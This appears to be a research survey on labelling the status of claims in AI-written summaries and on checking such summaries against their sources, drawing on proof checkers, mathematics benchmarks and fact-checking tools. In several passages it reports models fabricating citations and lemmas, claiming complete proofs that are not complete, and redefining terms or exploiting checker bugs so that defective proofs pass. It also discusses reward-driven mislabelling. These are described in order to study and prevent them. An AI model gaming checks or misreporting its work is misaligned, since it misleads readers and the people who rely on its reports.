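With these penalties, the best label is "predicted", even though it has only a 30% chance of being correct. If all mistakes were penalized equally, the best label would be "proven". With the same unequal penalties but only "proven" and "predicted" as possibilities, "proven" would be the better choice only when its probability was above 10/11, or about 91%.

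Labeling a probable theorem "predicted" isn't satisfying either. If searching for a proof carried a penalty of 0.5 and always settled the question, the assistant should search before choosing any label. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents with similarly unequal penalties. In one example, answering before the evidence is sufficient scores −7.42, while taking one step too many lowers the score very little.

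It would be safest to train the probabilities with the honest reward and apply the cost table afterwards. A medical publisher and a technology blog might want different cost tables, and either could change its table without retraining the model.

### Computing the label from a record of evidence

A model rewarded for its labels might learn to write plausible ones without checking anything. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues that training can shape everything in a text, including its hedges, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a model is fabricating. A program outside the model can instead compute the label from recorded evidence.

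The best-tested example is FactReview, a system for reviewing research papers. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe four main steps:

1. A language model extracts the paper's claims and notes what kinds of evidence each one needs.
2. Agents compare the claims with earlier literature, redo derivations, inspect the code and check the design of the experiments. Where possible, another agent runs the code.
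3. A language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and which side it favours.
4. A program applies fixed rules to assign a status.

A claim is *supported* if it has enough evidence and *unverified* if it has too little. It is *questioned* if it has a problem that the paper's authors might be able to resolve, and *flawed* if no reasonable explanation could resolve the problem. By default, a supported claim needs sufficient evidence from at least two-thirds of the relevant checks, so a claim with four checks needs it from three. The claim must also have no unresolved contradiction and no mismatch of scope.

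One paper claimed that text instructions controlled the appearance of its computer-generated cities. FactReview ran the code with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and found that the program passed the same description to the part that drew the scene both times. FactReview labelled the claim "questioned". A model that assessed the paper in a single step, without running the code, had labelled it "supported".

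Across 300 papers, FactReview labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questioned claims "supported", compared with 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But it also correctly labelled slightly fewer of the supported claims, 77.6% compared with 81.7% for Codex.

Yue and colleagues replaced the program that applied the rules in the last step with a language model that had the complete rules. They kept the claims, the evidence and the judgements of sufficiency the same. The share of bad claims labelled "supported" rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Developers should therefore run the rules for status labels as code where they can, instead of putting them in a prompt.

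FactReview has limits as a template for a summariser. It tried to run the code of 28 papers but got valid evidence for at least one claim from only 8 of them. Its annotators also started from claims that its own software had extracted, which may have raised its scores. Its label "supported" can apply to either a theorem or an experiment. A developer could separate the two by also using the kind of evidence, labelling a claim "proven" if a complete derivation supports it and "measured" if an experiment does.

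*AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, applies a similar requirement to an AI system that runs its own experiments. Each piece of evidence must include the action taken, its output and a stored file such as a log. The system accepts a claim only after a separate agent checks the evidence without having seen the reasoning behind the result. A project can end with its hypothesis supported, falsified or inconclusive. On one image-search task, an audit confirmed 5 problems in AutoResearch's work and 11 to 27 in other systems' work. The comparison tested whole systems on a single task, so the evidence rule may not explain the difference.

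### Rules that depend on bad measurements

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* shows what can go wrong when a label depends on numerical scores. Its specification includes these rules, and the first one that fits a claim determines the label:

| Order | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Evidence score below 0.05 |
| 2 | Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
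| 3 | Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | Stable | Evidence at least 0.60, and high values on three other scores |
| 5 | Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
| 6 | Uncertain | No other rule fits |

If freshness falls with the age of a source, the program could label a theorem from 1950 "outdated" despite a perfect proof, because it would check the third rule before the fourth. A status-label scheme would need to apply freshness to forecasts and open questions but not to valid proofs.

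The paper, whose two authors work for the company that develops the system, reports several failures in measuring support. One measure, which counts overlapping words, gave contradicted claims a higher average score (0.89) than supported ones (0.78). A sentence can contradict a claim while repeating most of its words, as "congestion rose by a fifth" does with "congestion fell by a fifth". The label rules do not use this measure.

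A separate detector caught 52 of 59 contradicted claims in a constructed test. On real answers, its main version flagged 33 of the 59 that contained invented material, but also 46 of the 137 that did not. In 118 of 221 cases in another experiment, the software cut the passage containing the answer before the model could read it. The repaired software kept the passage in all 221. Tests of whether the labels are consistent and appropriately cautious have been proposed but not carried out.

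Identifying the kind of evidence is also difficult. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a tool for examining the citations in AI answers, which sorts supporting passages by how directly they bear on a claim. When a student reader checked these categories, only 36.4% of the passages the tool called "first-degree" evidence contained original data or results. Another 40% contained theoretical arguments, synthesis or interpretation. A rule that turned every "first-degree" passage into a "measured" label would often be wrong.

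Software can record where a claim came from without using a model to classify it. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) marks a claim as coming from the model's memory, a retrieved document, a derivation or the user, according to which part of the system produced it. This stops the model from presenting something it remembered as something it looked up, but it doesn't show whether a retrieved claim is a theorem or a forecast.

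### How training could fail

A model might learn to label everything "unknown" if that label earns reward too easily, much as CalBrief's rules downgraded nearly every conclusion. Developers can counter this by measuring how many well-supported claims keep their proper label. FactReview tested this trade-off by changing how much evidence "supported" required. The most lenient setting recognised 84.7% of supported claims, up from 77.6%, but raised the share of bad claims labelled "supported" from 6.8% to 10.4%. A reward for the four status labels could also require the model to name the missing evidence before it earns points for "unknown", though this is untested.

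The opposite problem can arise if open questions are rare in the training data. *OpenFC* (2026) trains a fact-checking system by giving "not enough information" examples 1.5 times the weight of supported or refuted ones, and reports that this made learning more balanced across labels.

Copying cue words is harder to detect, because "we expect" often signals a forecast. To counter it, a developer could keep the sentence the same and change the evidence, pairing the sentence about drivers spending a third more time with a proof in one example and a simulation in another. The model then could not infer the label from the wording alone. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses this approach to train models to judge whether they have enough evidence to answer a question. The approach has not been applied to the four status labels.

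A model could also learn the style of one field, and then label a physics conjecture as if it were a biology hypothesis. The training data should therefore include examples of every label in every field, except for at least one field held back for testing, as Igoe and colleagues did with biological hypotheses. Invented subject matter can help expose memorisation. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) fine-tunes a small model to answer "unconfirmed" or "unknown" about fictional companies, and uses different names in training and testing so that the model cannot rely on what it already knows.

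Finally, the prose may contradict a correct label. Gumus's medical agents usually named an acceptable level of certainty, yet often worded the finding too strongly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes making each claim a structured output with separate fields for its hypothesis, strength, scope and status. The system would then have to write a sentence that fits all four. *Truth for Believable AI* gives each level of certainty a fixed sentence template. Templates would make a long summary repetitive. These also cover certainty rather than status, so a developer would need to write and test a separate set for the four labels.

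## How can an assistant know what is proven, forecast or open today?

An assistant can label every claim in a source correctly and still mislead its reader, because a claim's status can change after the source appears. Papers on algebraic complexity from before November 2026 correctly called VP ≠ VNP an open conjecture, but two AI companies have since published proofs that a computer can check, so the label today is "proven". A summary of such a paper needs two dated labels, one for when the paper appeared and one for today. An assistant could write, "The paper, from 2019, treats VP ≠ VNP as open. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of it, with versions in Lean, in November 2026."

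The VP ≠ VNP conjecture is about two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and do this for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but even the fastest known way to calculate a permanent needs roughly twice as many steps each time the table gains a row and a column. The conjecture, which Leslie Valiant made in 1979, is that no small circuit built only from additions and multiplications can calculate permanents (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, 2026). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs about four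 hours apart, both with versions that a computer can check.

People often call VP ≠ VNP the algebraic version of P ≠ NP, so an assistant could easily mark P ≠ NP as proven too, although it is still open. Naru News points out that an ordinary computer can handle strings of 0s and 1s in any way, which allows more shortcuts than a circuit that can only add and multiply.

### What a proof checker establishes

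Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go. A person or a model then replaces the placeholder with a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of problems written in Lean, and counts a solution as correct only if the kernel accepts it and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

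When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. In one example from the collection, a definition of polynomials with odd coefficients required every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every power above its highest, and 0 is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about "all polynomials with odd coefficients", even a false one, because there could be no counterexample.

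*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a method in which one copy of GPT-5 writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another criticises it until it finds no fault. The first copy then translates the proof into Lean. A person only has to check that the premises and conclusion match the original theorem, and Lean checks the steps between them. If both checks succeed, an assistant can label the theorem "proven", but the label doesn't cover the proof in ordinary language, which may still contain a mistake.

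Their paper is also a good test for a summariser, because an assistant that read only the abstract would label the results "proven". The abstract reports that the method closed almost a third of 66 open conjectures about a type of number. A note above the abstract warns that checking is still under way and readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct.

A checker can also fail in rarer ways. A model can redefine a term inside the file so that the kernel accepts a proof of a different statement. Separate tools such as SafeVerify and Comparator guard against this. Boldt (2026) notes in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that models have also found bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, that let defective proofs through. Boldt still considers a formal proof much more likely to be correct than a long, novel informal one, and argues that anyone who reports a proof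 by a language model should supply a formal proof.

### A register of open and solved problems

An assistant can look up the status of some mathematical claims in Formal Conjectures instead of inferring it from old papers. Formal Conjectures opened in May 2025 and contained 7,559 statements by autumn 2026, each with a category.

| Category | Statements | Contents | Closest status label |
|---|---|---|---|
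| Research open | 1,642 | Problems with no known solution | Unknown |
| Research solved | 2,923 | Problems with a known solution | Proven |
| Textbook, API and test | 2,994 | Standard results, general lemmas and checks on definitions | Proven, in nearly all cases |

A "solved" label also needs to show whether the conjecture was proved or disproved, and what type of proof was used. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, was solved by a counterexample in July 2026. Only 42% of the solved problems have a known formal proof, and the rest depend on proofs that people have checked.

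When the kernel accepts a proof of an open problem, people check that the formal statement captures the intended problem, then move the problem to "research solved". The project also froze a set of 100 open problems to compare systems over time. It has since reclassified 17 of them: 13 have formal proofs, 1 followed from a related result, and 3 turned out to have been settled already in the literature.

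Less formal lists may be more likely to miss existing solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, describes a project that screened 700 conjectures labelled "open" in a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The project resolved 13 of them, including 8 for which it found an existing solution in the literature. An "open" label in a database means that its maintainers do not know of a solution.

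The formal statements contain errors too. Contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. In 48% of these, the person writing the Lean version misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a condition. Another 35% involved subtleties of Lean, as in the polynomial example. In 16 cases, the error was in the source.

An audit of 100 formal statements with known answers found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could lead an assistant to label the original claim "proven" when the proof covers an easier theorem. This risk is also lower if someone wrote the formal statement before the proof existed, because the proof's author could not have shaped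 the statement to fit the proof.

### Two theorems about the same equations

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had this advantage because its formal statement came from Formal Conjectures with only superficial changes. The official version of the prize problem lists four alternatives, and OpenAI proved two of them on 8 September 2026. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth outside force that pushes it until its speed becomes infinite, which is called *blowup*. The total energy of the motion stays bounded.

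This left open whether a fluid could blow up without a force acting on it. Tao (2026) recounts in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that it can, along with a version that a computer can check. A force of zero is a special case of a smooth force, so blowup without a force is a stronger claim than blowup with a smooth force, and an assistant should track the two separately.

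| Claim | August 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth flow can blow up under a smooth outside force | Unknown | Proven | Proven |
| A smooth flow can blow up with no outside force | Unknown | Unknown | Proven |

A summary that said in October "fluids can blow up on their own, according to a new proof" would have dropped a condition and presented an open question as a theorem. The same sentence would be correct in December. An outdated source can also make a proven claim look open. *From Solvers to Research* covers records up to 20 October, so anyone who relied on it in December would miss the second theorem. The survey also separates whether a checker has accepted a proof from questions of credit and prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said in September that it would take its time over both questions, and its decision will not change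 the status label.

Each result in a collection needs its own label. In October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so saying "OpenAI solved 372 open problems" would have been an overclaim for more than a third of them. The paper also reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so an assistant must also be able to remove the label "proven".

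### When a model's proof is not a proof

A model can produce something that looks like a proof but isn't one. The First Proof project tests for this with research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so a model can't find the answers online. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such problems in *First Proof* and described the best answers they had obtained from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think.

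At least two answers were essentially correct, and one was more efficient than the mathematician's own. Several others misstated the status of a claim. For one problem, ChatGPT cited a note on the problem author's website as containing a detailed proof, but the note contained only a short sketch. On another problem, models cited nonexistent lemmas and, in one case, a nonexistent paper. On a third, they often answered a related question that somebody had already solved. ChatGPT reported that it could not answer a problem about graphs and gave a correct partial result instead.

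The project also let companies and the public try the problems for about a week. Together they solved at least six, according to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, but some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped. For example, OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that people sometimes suggested strategies and picked the best of several attempts.

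For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that four systems produced 39 solutions and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The failures of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro included three errors that bear directly on status labels:

- It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contained no such theorem.
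- It cited published sources for a lemma that they did not contain. A slightly weaker version of the lemma would amount to a conjecture that is still open.
- It claimed a complete proof after misquoting a result. The published result held "almost everywhere", and the proof needed it to hold everywhere.

The third error would be hard for a non-expert to find. Referees also noticed that the systems often treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, so a proof could look careful but have a gap in one of its hardest steps. Some submissions did say that they were incomplete. ChatGPT had little encouragement to do so, since its prompt included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved".

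*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned 16 of the submissions into a test of whether software can find such errors. Thirteen of the proofs contained a total of 24 distinct errors. These figures are not an estimate of how often models make errors, because the test excluded one system and kept only proofs on which the referees agreed.

The third round, in October, used newer models and gave them a reason to leave answers blank, because referees scored each solution from −1 to 1 and a blank answer scored 0. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems, and *From Solvers to Research* reports how many problems each passed by scoring at least 0.5.

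| System | Main model | Problems passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, so its three passes came from five attempts. MerLean passed four problems. If each pass earned one point and each failed attempt lost one, Siege would score 1, and MerLean would score −2 if it attempted all ten.

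First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June, although the problems were different. Every submission from Humanize contained major errors. Citations had improved but were still a weakness, and only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate ones. The best systems can therefore often prove a new result at this level, but an assistant should not label a claim "proven" based on a model's proof until a qualified person or a proof checker has accepted it.

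### What to do with a forecast when its date arrives

A good forecast comes with a date on which to check it, whereas a proof can settle a conjecture at any time. For each forecast, the assistant should record the author, the date it was made, the date it can be checked, any stated probability or conditions, and the measure that will decide the outcome.

When the date arrives, the assistant should add the outcome as a new claim and leave the forecast as it was. "The office forecast in 2026 that congestion would fall by a fifth" stays true whatever happens. The invented traffic forecast, which applied only if most drivers used the service, could end in any of these ways:

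| Situation in 2035 | Label for the outcome | Note on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Most drivers use the service, and congestion has fallen by 22% | Measured | Came true |
| Most drivers use the service, and congestion has fallen by 5% | Measured | Did not come true |
| Few drivers use the service, and congestion has fallen by 22% | Measured | Never tested, because its condition was not met |
| Most drivers use the service, but nobody has measured congestion | Unknown | Unresolved |

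If the office had given a probability of 70%, a single outcome could not show that the probability was wrong. It would count towards the office's calibration along with its other forecasts. An assistant that finds the forecast in 2036 but can't find an outcome should say that the date has passed. It should not describe the event as still to come or assume that it happened.

Tests by Rao and colleagues and by Belem and colleagues showed that models sometimes describe plans or expected effects as facts. Neither study tested forecasts whose dates had passed.

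New information can also change a forecast before its date. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested whether models revise their probabilities as human forecasters do. They collected 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item from Metaculus, a site where people publish forecasts. Each model gave a probability before and after seeing the news, and the researchers compared its revision with the change in the human forecasters' combined probability over the same period. They used this standard instead of the final outcome because a forecaster who called an event unlikely may have judged the evidence well even if the event happened.

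The six models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, matched the direction of change in the human forecasts (up, down or no change) in only 22–35% of cases. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their answers too little. The low agreement doesn't fit the claim about direction well, though it may be partly due to the scoring. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, while the human average could move by a fraction of a percentage point. Even a tiny human movement counted as up or down, so a model that sensibly kept its answer at 6 would be marked wrong.

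Asking only for the direction worked better. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model chose the same direction as the human forecasters in 49% of cases when asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all. Agreement fell to 44% when the model saw all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. Showing models the human forecast did not measurably help either.

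These models are much weaker than current assistants, and other models can make the opposite mistake. The untrained Qwen3 model did so when Igoe and colleagues showed it new experimental results. An assistant that tracks forecasts should therefore report each revision with its author and date, and keep its own revisions separate from the forecaster's.

### Four kinds of not knowing

"It is not known whether the savings last" could mean that nobody has found out. It could also mean that the assistant can't work it out, that the paper it is reading doesn't mention it, or that its search missed a study that answers the question. Only the first meaning fits the label "unknown". The others need different wording, because the reader would do something different in each case.

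| What is missing | What the assistant could write | What the reader could do |
|---|---|---|
| An answer in the field | "No study had tested this as of March 2026" | Wait for research, or do some |
| The model's ability or knowledge | "I could not work this out, but others may have" | Ask an expert or a stronger model |
| A statement in the source | "The paper does not report this" | Read another source |
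| A result that the search should have found | "I found no study in these two databases" | Search more widely |

Two sets of test questions from 2023 are relevant to the first two. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, by Yin, Sun and colleagues, mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, including some on which scientists have no consensus. Models were worse than people at recognising the unanswerable ones. *Knowledge of Knowledge*, by Amayuelas and colleagues, introduced a similar set of "known unknowns". Such sets go out of date, as do the gap statements in GAPMAP. If one of them listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved, a correct answer would now be marked wrong.

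*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Some questions have unknown answers, while others leave out necessary information, contain false premises or depend on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. This is consistent with training that gives no reward for "I don't know". The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and a single abstention score does not show whether a model gave the right reason for declining.

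The third round of First Proof provides newer evidence on a model's own limits. Mathematicians had already solved all ten problems, and at least one of the five systems passed each of them. Siege's five blank answers therefore reflected its own limits rather than gaps in mathematics, and "unknown" would have been the wrong label for any of the ten problems. The result suggests that a current system can decline to answer when wrong answers are penalized, though two of the five answers Siege submitted still failed.

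The closest evidence on questions that a source does not answer comes from the short stories by Li and colleagues. Models tended to sound certain even when the story left the answer open. A summariser that makes this mistake fills a gap in the paper with a guess, and the reader cannot tell that the paper gave no answer.

A missed source is the hardest of the four to detect because it looks the same to the assistant as a source that does not exist. In the second round of First Proof, ProofCouncil proved part of a result about probability but did not identify its main tool as a case of a well-known conjecture. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that, with that connection, it could have found a published theorem that covered further cases. The medical agents that Gumus tested failed far more often when they did not find the relevant review than when they read it.

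A quick search can also give false reassurance. Le Duc and Liberti believed they were the first to use a language model to close open conjectures from the mathematical literature. When they asked ChatGPT to look for earlier cases, it answered after 32 seconds that there were none under their strict definition. They took this as support for their belief, but it was weak support, since a poor search could have produced the same answer. An assistant should record where it looked, what it searched for and when, so that a reader can judge how much an empty result means.

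### One claim through three changes of label

The invented history below follows the claim that drivers who receive coordinated route advice still save at least 5% of their driving time after a year.

| Date | What happened | Label | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | No study has followed drivers for a year | Unknown | The date, and the missing evidence: a year-long trial |
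| January 2027 | A research team starts a trial and gives the claim a 70% chance of being true by June 2028 | Predicted | The team, the date, the horizon and the probability |
| June 2028 | The trial reports that 1,900 drivers in one city saved 6% after a year | Measured | The sample, the comparison group and the method; the forecast came true |
| February 2029 | The team withdraws the result because its software had stopped recording drivers who ignored the advice | Unknown | The withdrawn figure and the reason; the forecast is unresolved again |

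In January 2027 the field still has no answer, but "predicted" is more informative than "unknown" because someone has now committed to a probability and a date. In February 2029 the claim may still be true, since withdrawing the evidence for a claim does not refute it. The June 2028 paper will still contain the claim that drivers saved 6%, and an assistant that summarises the paper without checking for the withdrawal will still label the claim "measured".

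## How can a labelled summary be checked against its sources?

To check a labelled summary, a person or program has to compare each claim with the source on content, status, strength and scope, then look for qualifications the summary left out. Most automatic checkers give each claim a single verdict, such as "supported". A claim can get that verdict even when the summary has dropped a "may" or presented a forecast as a finding.

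### A checking procedure

1. Split the summary into atomic claims. Keep the label, hedges and conditions of each one.
2. Find every passage in the source that supports, limits or contradicts each claim.
3. Compare content: the people or things involved, the figures and the direction of any effect.
4. Compare status: whether the source offers a proof, an observation, a forecast or an open question.
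5. Compare strength: whether the summary sounds more or less certain than the source.
6. Compare scope: the population, period, conditions and assumptions.
7. Read the source passages that match no claim, and ask whether leaving any of them out would mislead a reader.

If no passage matches a claim, the checker should record "not found" and skip the remaining comparisons. The claim may still be true, but it didn't come from this source.

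Software can lose a hedge when it splits a sentence into claims, which is the first step of checking. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses three rules to check the split: each claim makes one assertion, names and figures are kept, and no claim repeats another. None of the rules covers words such as "may", so a program could split "The change may have reduced waits and costs" into "The change reduced waits" and "The change reduced costs" without breaking a rule. A prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires every qualifier to appear in at least one atomic claim. That helps, but both claims in this example need "may", and putting it in only one would meet the requirement.

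Some claims also need context from the rest of the text. In an example from Tran and colleagues, splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein produces the claim "He received the Nobel Prize", and the program has to replace "He" with his name. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds a filter for statements that nobody could verify, such as hypothetical examples.

At the second step, finding one relevant passage is much easier than finding all of them. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, searched abstracts for evidence about 166 scientific claims. For 94% of the claims, the top five sentences included at least one that annotators had marked as evidence. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, searched the full text of papers for everything relevant to a claim, and the top 20 passages from their best system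 contained only 48% of it. One passage may be enough to confirm a figure, but the limits of a finding could be stated anywhere in the paper. If the paper fits in the model's input, giving it the whole text is safer.

A checker comparing how strongly a summary and its source state a claim should see both texts together. Belem and colleagues tested older estimators that rate the certainty of one text at a time on pairs of texts in which they had deliberately changed the certainty. The estimators gave almost every text a high score and missed many of the changes, which is one reason Belem and colleagues' own judge compares texts in pairs.

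### A worked example

The following extract and summary are both invented, although Little's law is a real theorem about queues. The extract comes from a paper dated January 2026:

1. By Little's law, if a queue does not keep growing, the average number of people waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait.
2. At one clinic, we compared 40 days with a nurse at the entrance and 40 days without one.
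3. The average wait was 22 minutes with the nurse and 31 minutes without.
4. The nurse may have reduced the number of patients who left without being seen.
5. The nurse's pay added £240 a day to staffing costs.
6. We expect the average wait to fall below 20 minutes by October 2026.
7. No study has tested whether such a nurse affects patients' health.
8. All the days with the nurse were in July and August, when the clinic has fewer patients.

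An assistant wrote this summary in December 2026:

> The average number of people waiting in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait (proven). In an 80-day comparison at one clinic, a nurse at the entrance cut the average wait from 31 to 22 minutes and reduced the number of patients who left without being seen (measured). The average wait had fallen below 20 minutes by October 2026 (measured). The nurse may raise staffing costs (predicted), and as of January 2026 no study had tested whether such a nurse affects patients' health (unknown).

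The four sentences contain six claims.

| Claim | Source sentences | Content | Status | Strength | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number waiting equals arrival rate times wait | 1 | Same | Same | Same | Broader: the queue must not keep growing |
| The nurse cut the wait from 31 to 22 minutes | 2, 3 | Same | Same | Stronger: a difference became an effect of the nurse | Same |
| The nurse reduced the number who left | 4 | Same | Same | Stronger: "may" is missing | Same |
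| The wait fell below 20 minutes | 6 | Same | Higher: a forecast became a measurement | Stronger: "we expect" is missing | Same |
| The nurse may raise costs | 5 | Same, without the figure | Lower: a measurement became a forecast | Weaker: "may" is new | Same |
| No study has tested the effect on health | 7 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

At the last step, sentence 8 is the only one that matches no claim. Waits would probably be shorter in quiet months even without a nurse, so a reader needs this sentence to judge the second claim. A corrected summary can still be four sentences long:

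> If a queue does not keep growing, the average number of people waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait (proven). In an 80-day comparison at one clinic, the average wait was 22 minutes with a nurse at the entrance and 31 without, but all the days with the nurse were in quieter months (measured). The nurse added £240 a day to costs and may have reduced the number of patients who left without being seen (measured). In January 2026 the researchers expected the average wait to fall below 20 minutes by October (predicted). At that time, no study had tested whether such a nurse affects patients' health (unknown).

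Only one of the six original claims passes every comparison. A checker that looked only for matching subjects and figures would approve all six, because each claim has a source sentence on the same subject and every figure in the summary appears in the source.

### How standard checkers work

Many later checkers follow the approach of FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore splits a long answer into atomic claims, compares each with a trusted source, and reports the share that the source supports. If the source supports five of six claims, the score is 83%.

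Many checkers use an *entailment* model to compare each claim in a summary with a source passage. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. The model gives separate probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024, is a small model trained to classify whether a document supports a claim. Larger language models generated the pairs of documents and claims used to train it. Among its successors, FactCG adds training examples that combine several facts, and ClearCheck generates reasoning before its answer. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose model for a verdict.

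*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on six sets of claims labelled as supported or unsupported. Average macro-F1 was 81.4% for MiniCheck, 80.3% for FactCG, 79.4% for ClearCheck and 85.9% for GPT-5. The specialised checkers scored fairly close to GPT-5, a much larger model, but none of these scores measures how often a checker detected that a summary had dropped a hedge.

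Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues used an entailment model that read one sentence at a time to label 2,035 scientific and clinical claims as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. Its macro-F1 was 0.32. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which read five sentences together, scored 0.64 to 0.79. Part of the gap comes from the formula the researchers used to combine the entailment results. It ignored the probability that a sentence was neutral, so a claim could count as supported even when its evidence was 97% neutral.

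All three language models became less accurate when their verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" was accepted only if the entailment model agreed. For Qwen3 8B, this rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones.

### Why "supported" can miss a lost "may"

"The nurse may have reduced the number" does not entail "The nurse reduced the number", so a perfect entailment checker would reject the second sentence if the first were its source. Real checkers can miss the difference if they are trained on examples labelled as though it didn't matter. *SciClaimHunt* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 100,000 scientific claims for training checkers, includes the claim that wearing masks "will stop" the spread of COVID-19 and labels it "supported" by evidence that masks are "effective in reducing the spread". The collection's unsupported claims come from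 reversing a claim, changing its numbers or names, or pairing it with the wrong paper. None of these methods produces a claim that is wrong only because it is too strong.

The available verdicts can also prevent a judge from reporting a missing "may". The system in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses four verdicts, and none covers this error: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. When the system filters a new answer, it also scores each claim by its similarity to the retrieved documents, and deleting one word probably changes that score very little.

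Instructions for LLM judges can be just as vague. On one five-point scale in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a "factual distortion" lowers the score, but the instructions don't specify whether a lost hedge counts as one. SmoothScore's instructions, in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, are clearer because they treat a claim's hedges as part of its meaning.

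### Scoring a claim against its evidence

RIGOURATE checks whether a claim goes beyond the evidence in its own paper. James and colleagues collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers, and searched the rest of each paper for relevant text, tables and figures. Eight language models then scored each claim for overstatement from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments. The average of these scores served as the correct answer for the test claims.

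Fine-tuning improved both the search for evidence and the scoring of overstatement. The share of relevant evidence among the top 20 passages rose from 41% to 48% for the best search model. Agreement with the correct overstatement scores (1 is perfect) rose from 0.32 to 0.53 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and reached 0.58 when the model was also given the figures and tables. The best model without fine-tuning scored 0.49.

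These gains partly show that a small model can learn to imitate larger ones, because the scores treated as correct came from language models, including a larger relative of Qwen3-VL-8B. Two researchers also rated 30 claims, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at 0.62 (Krippendorff's alpha). This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the figure does not measure how well the two researchers agreed with each other.

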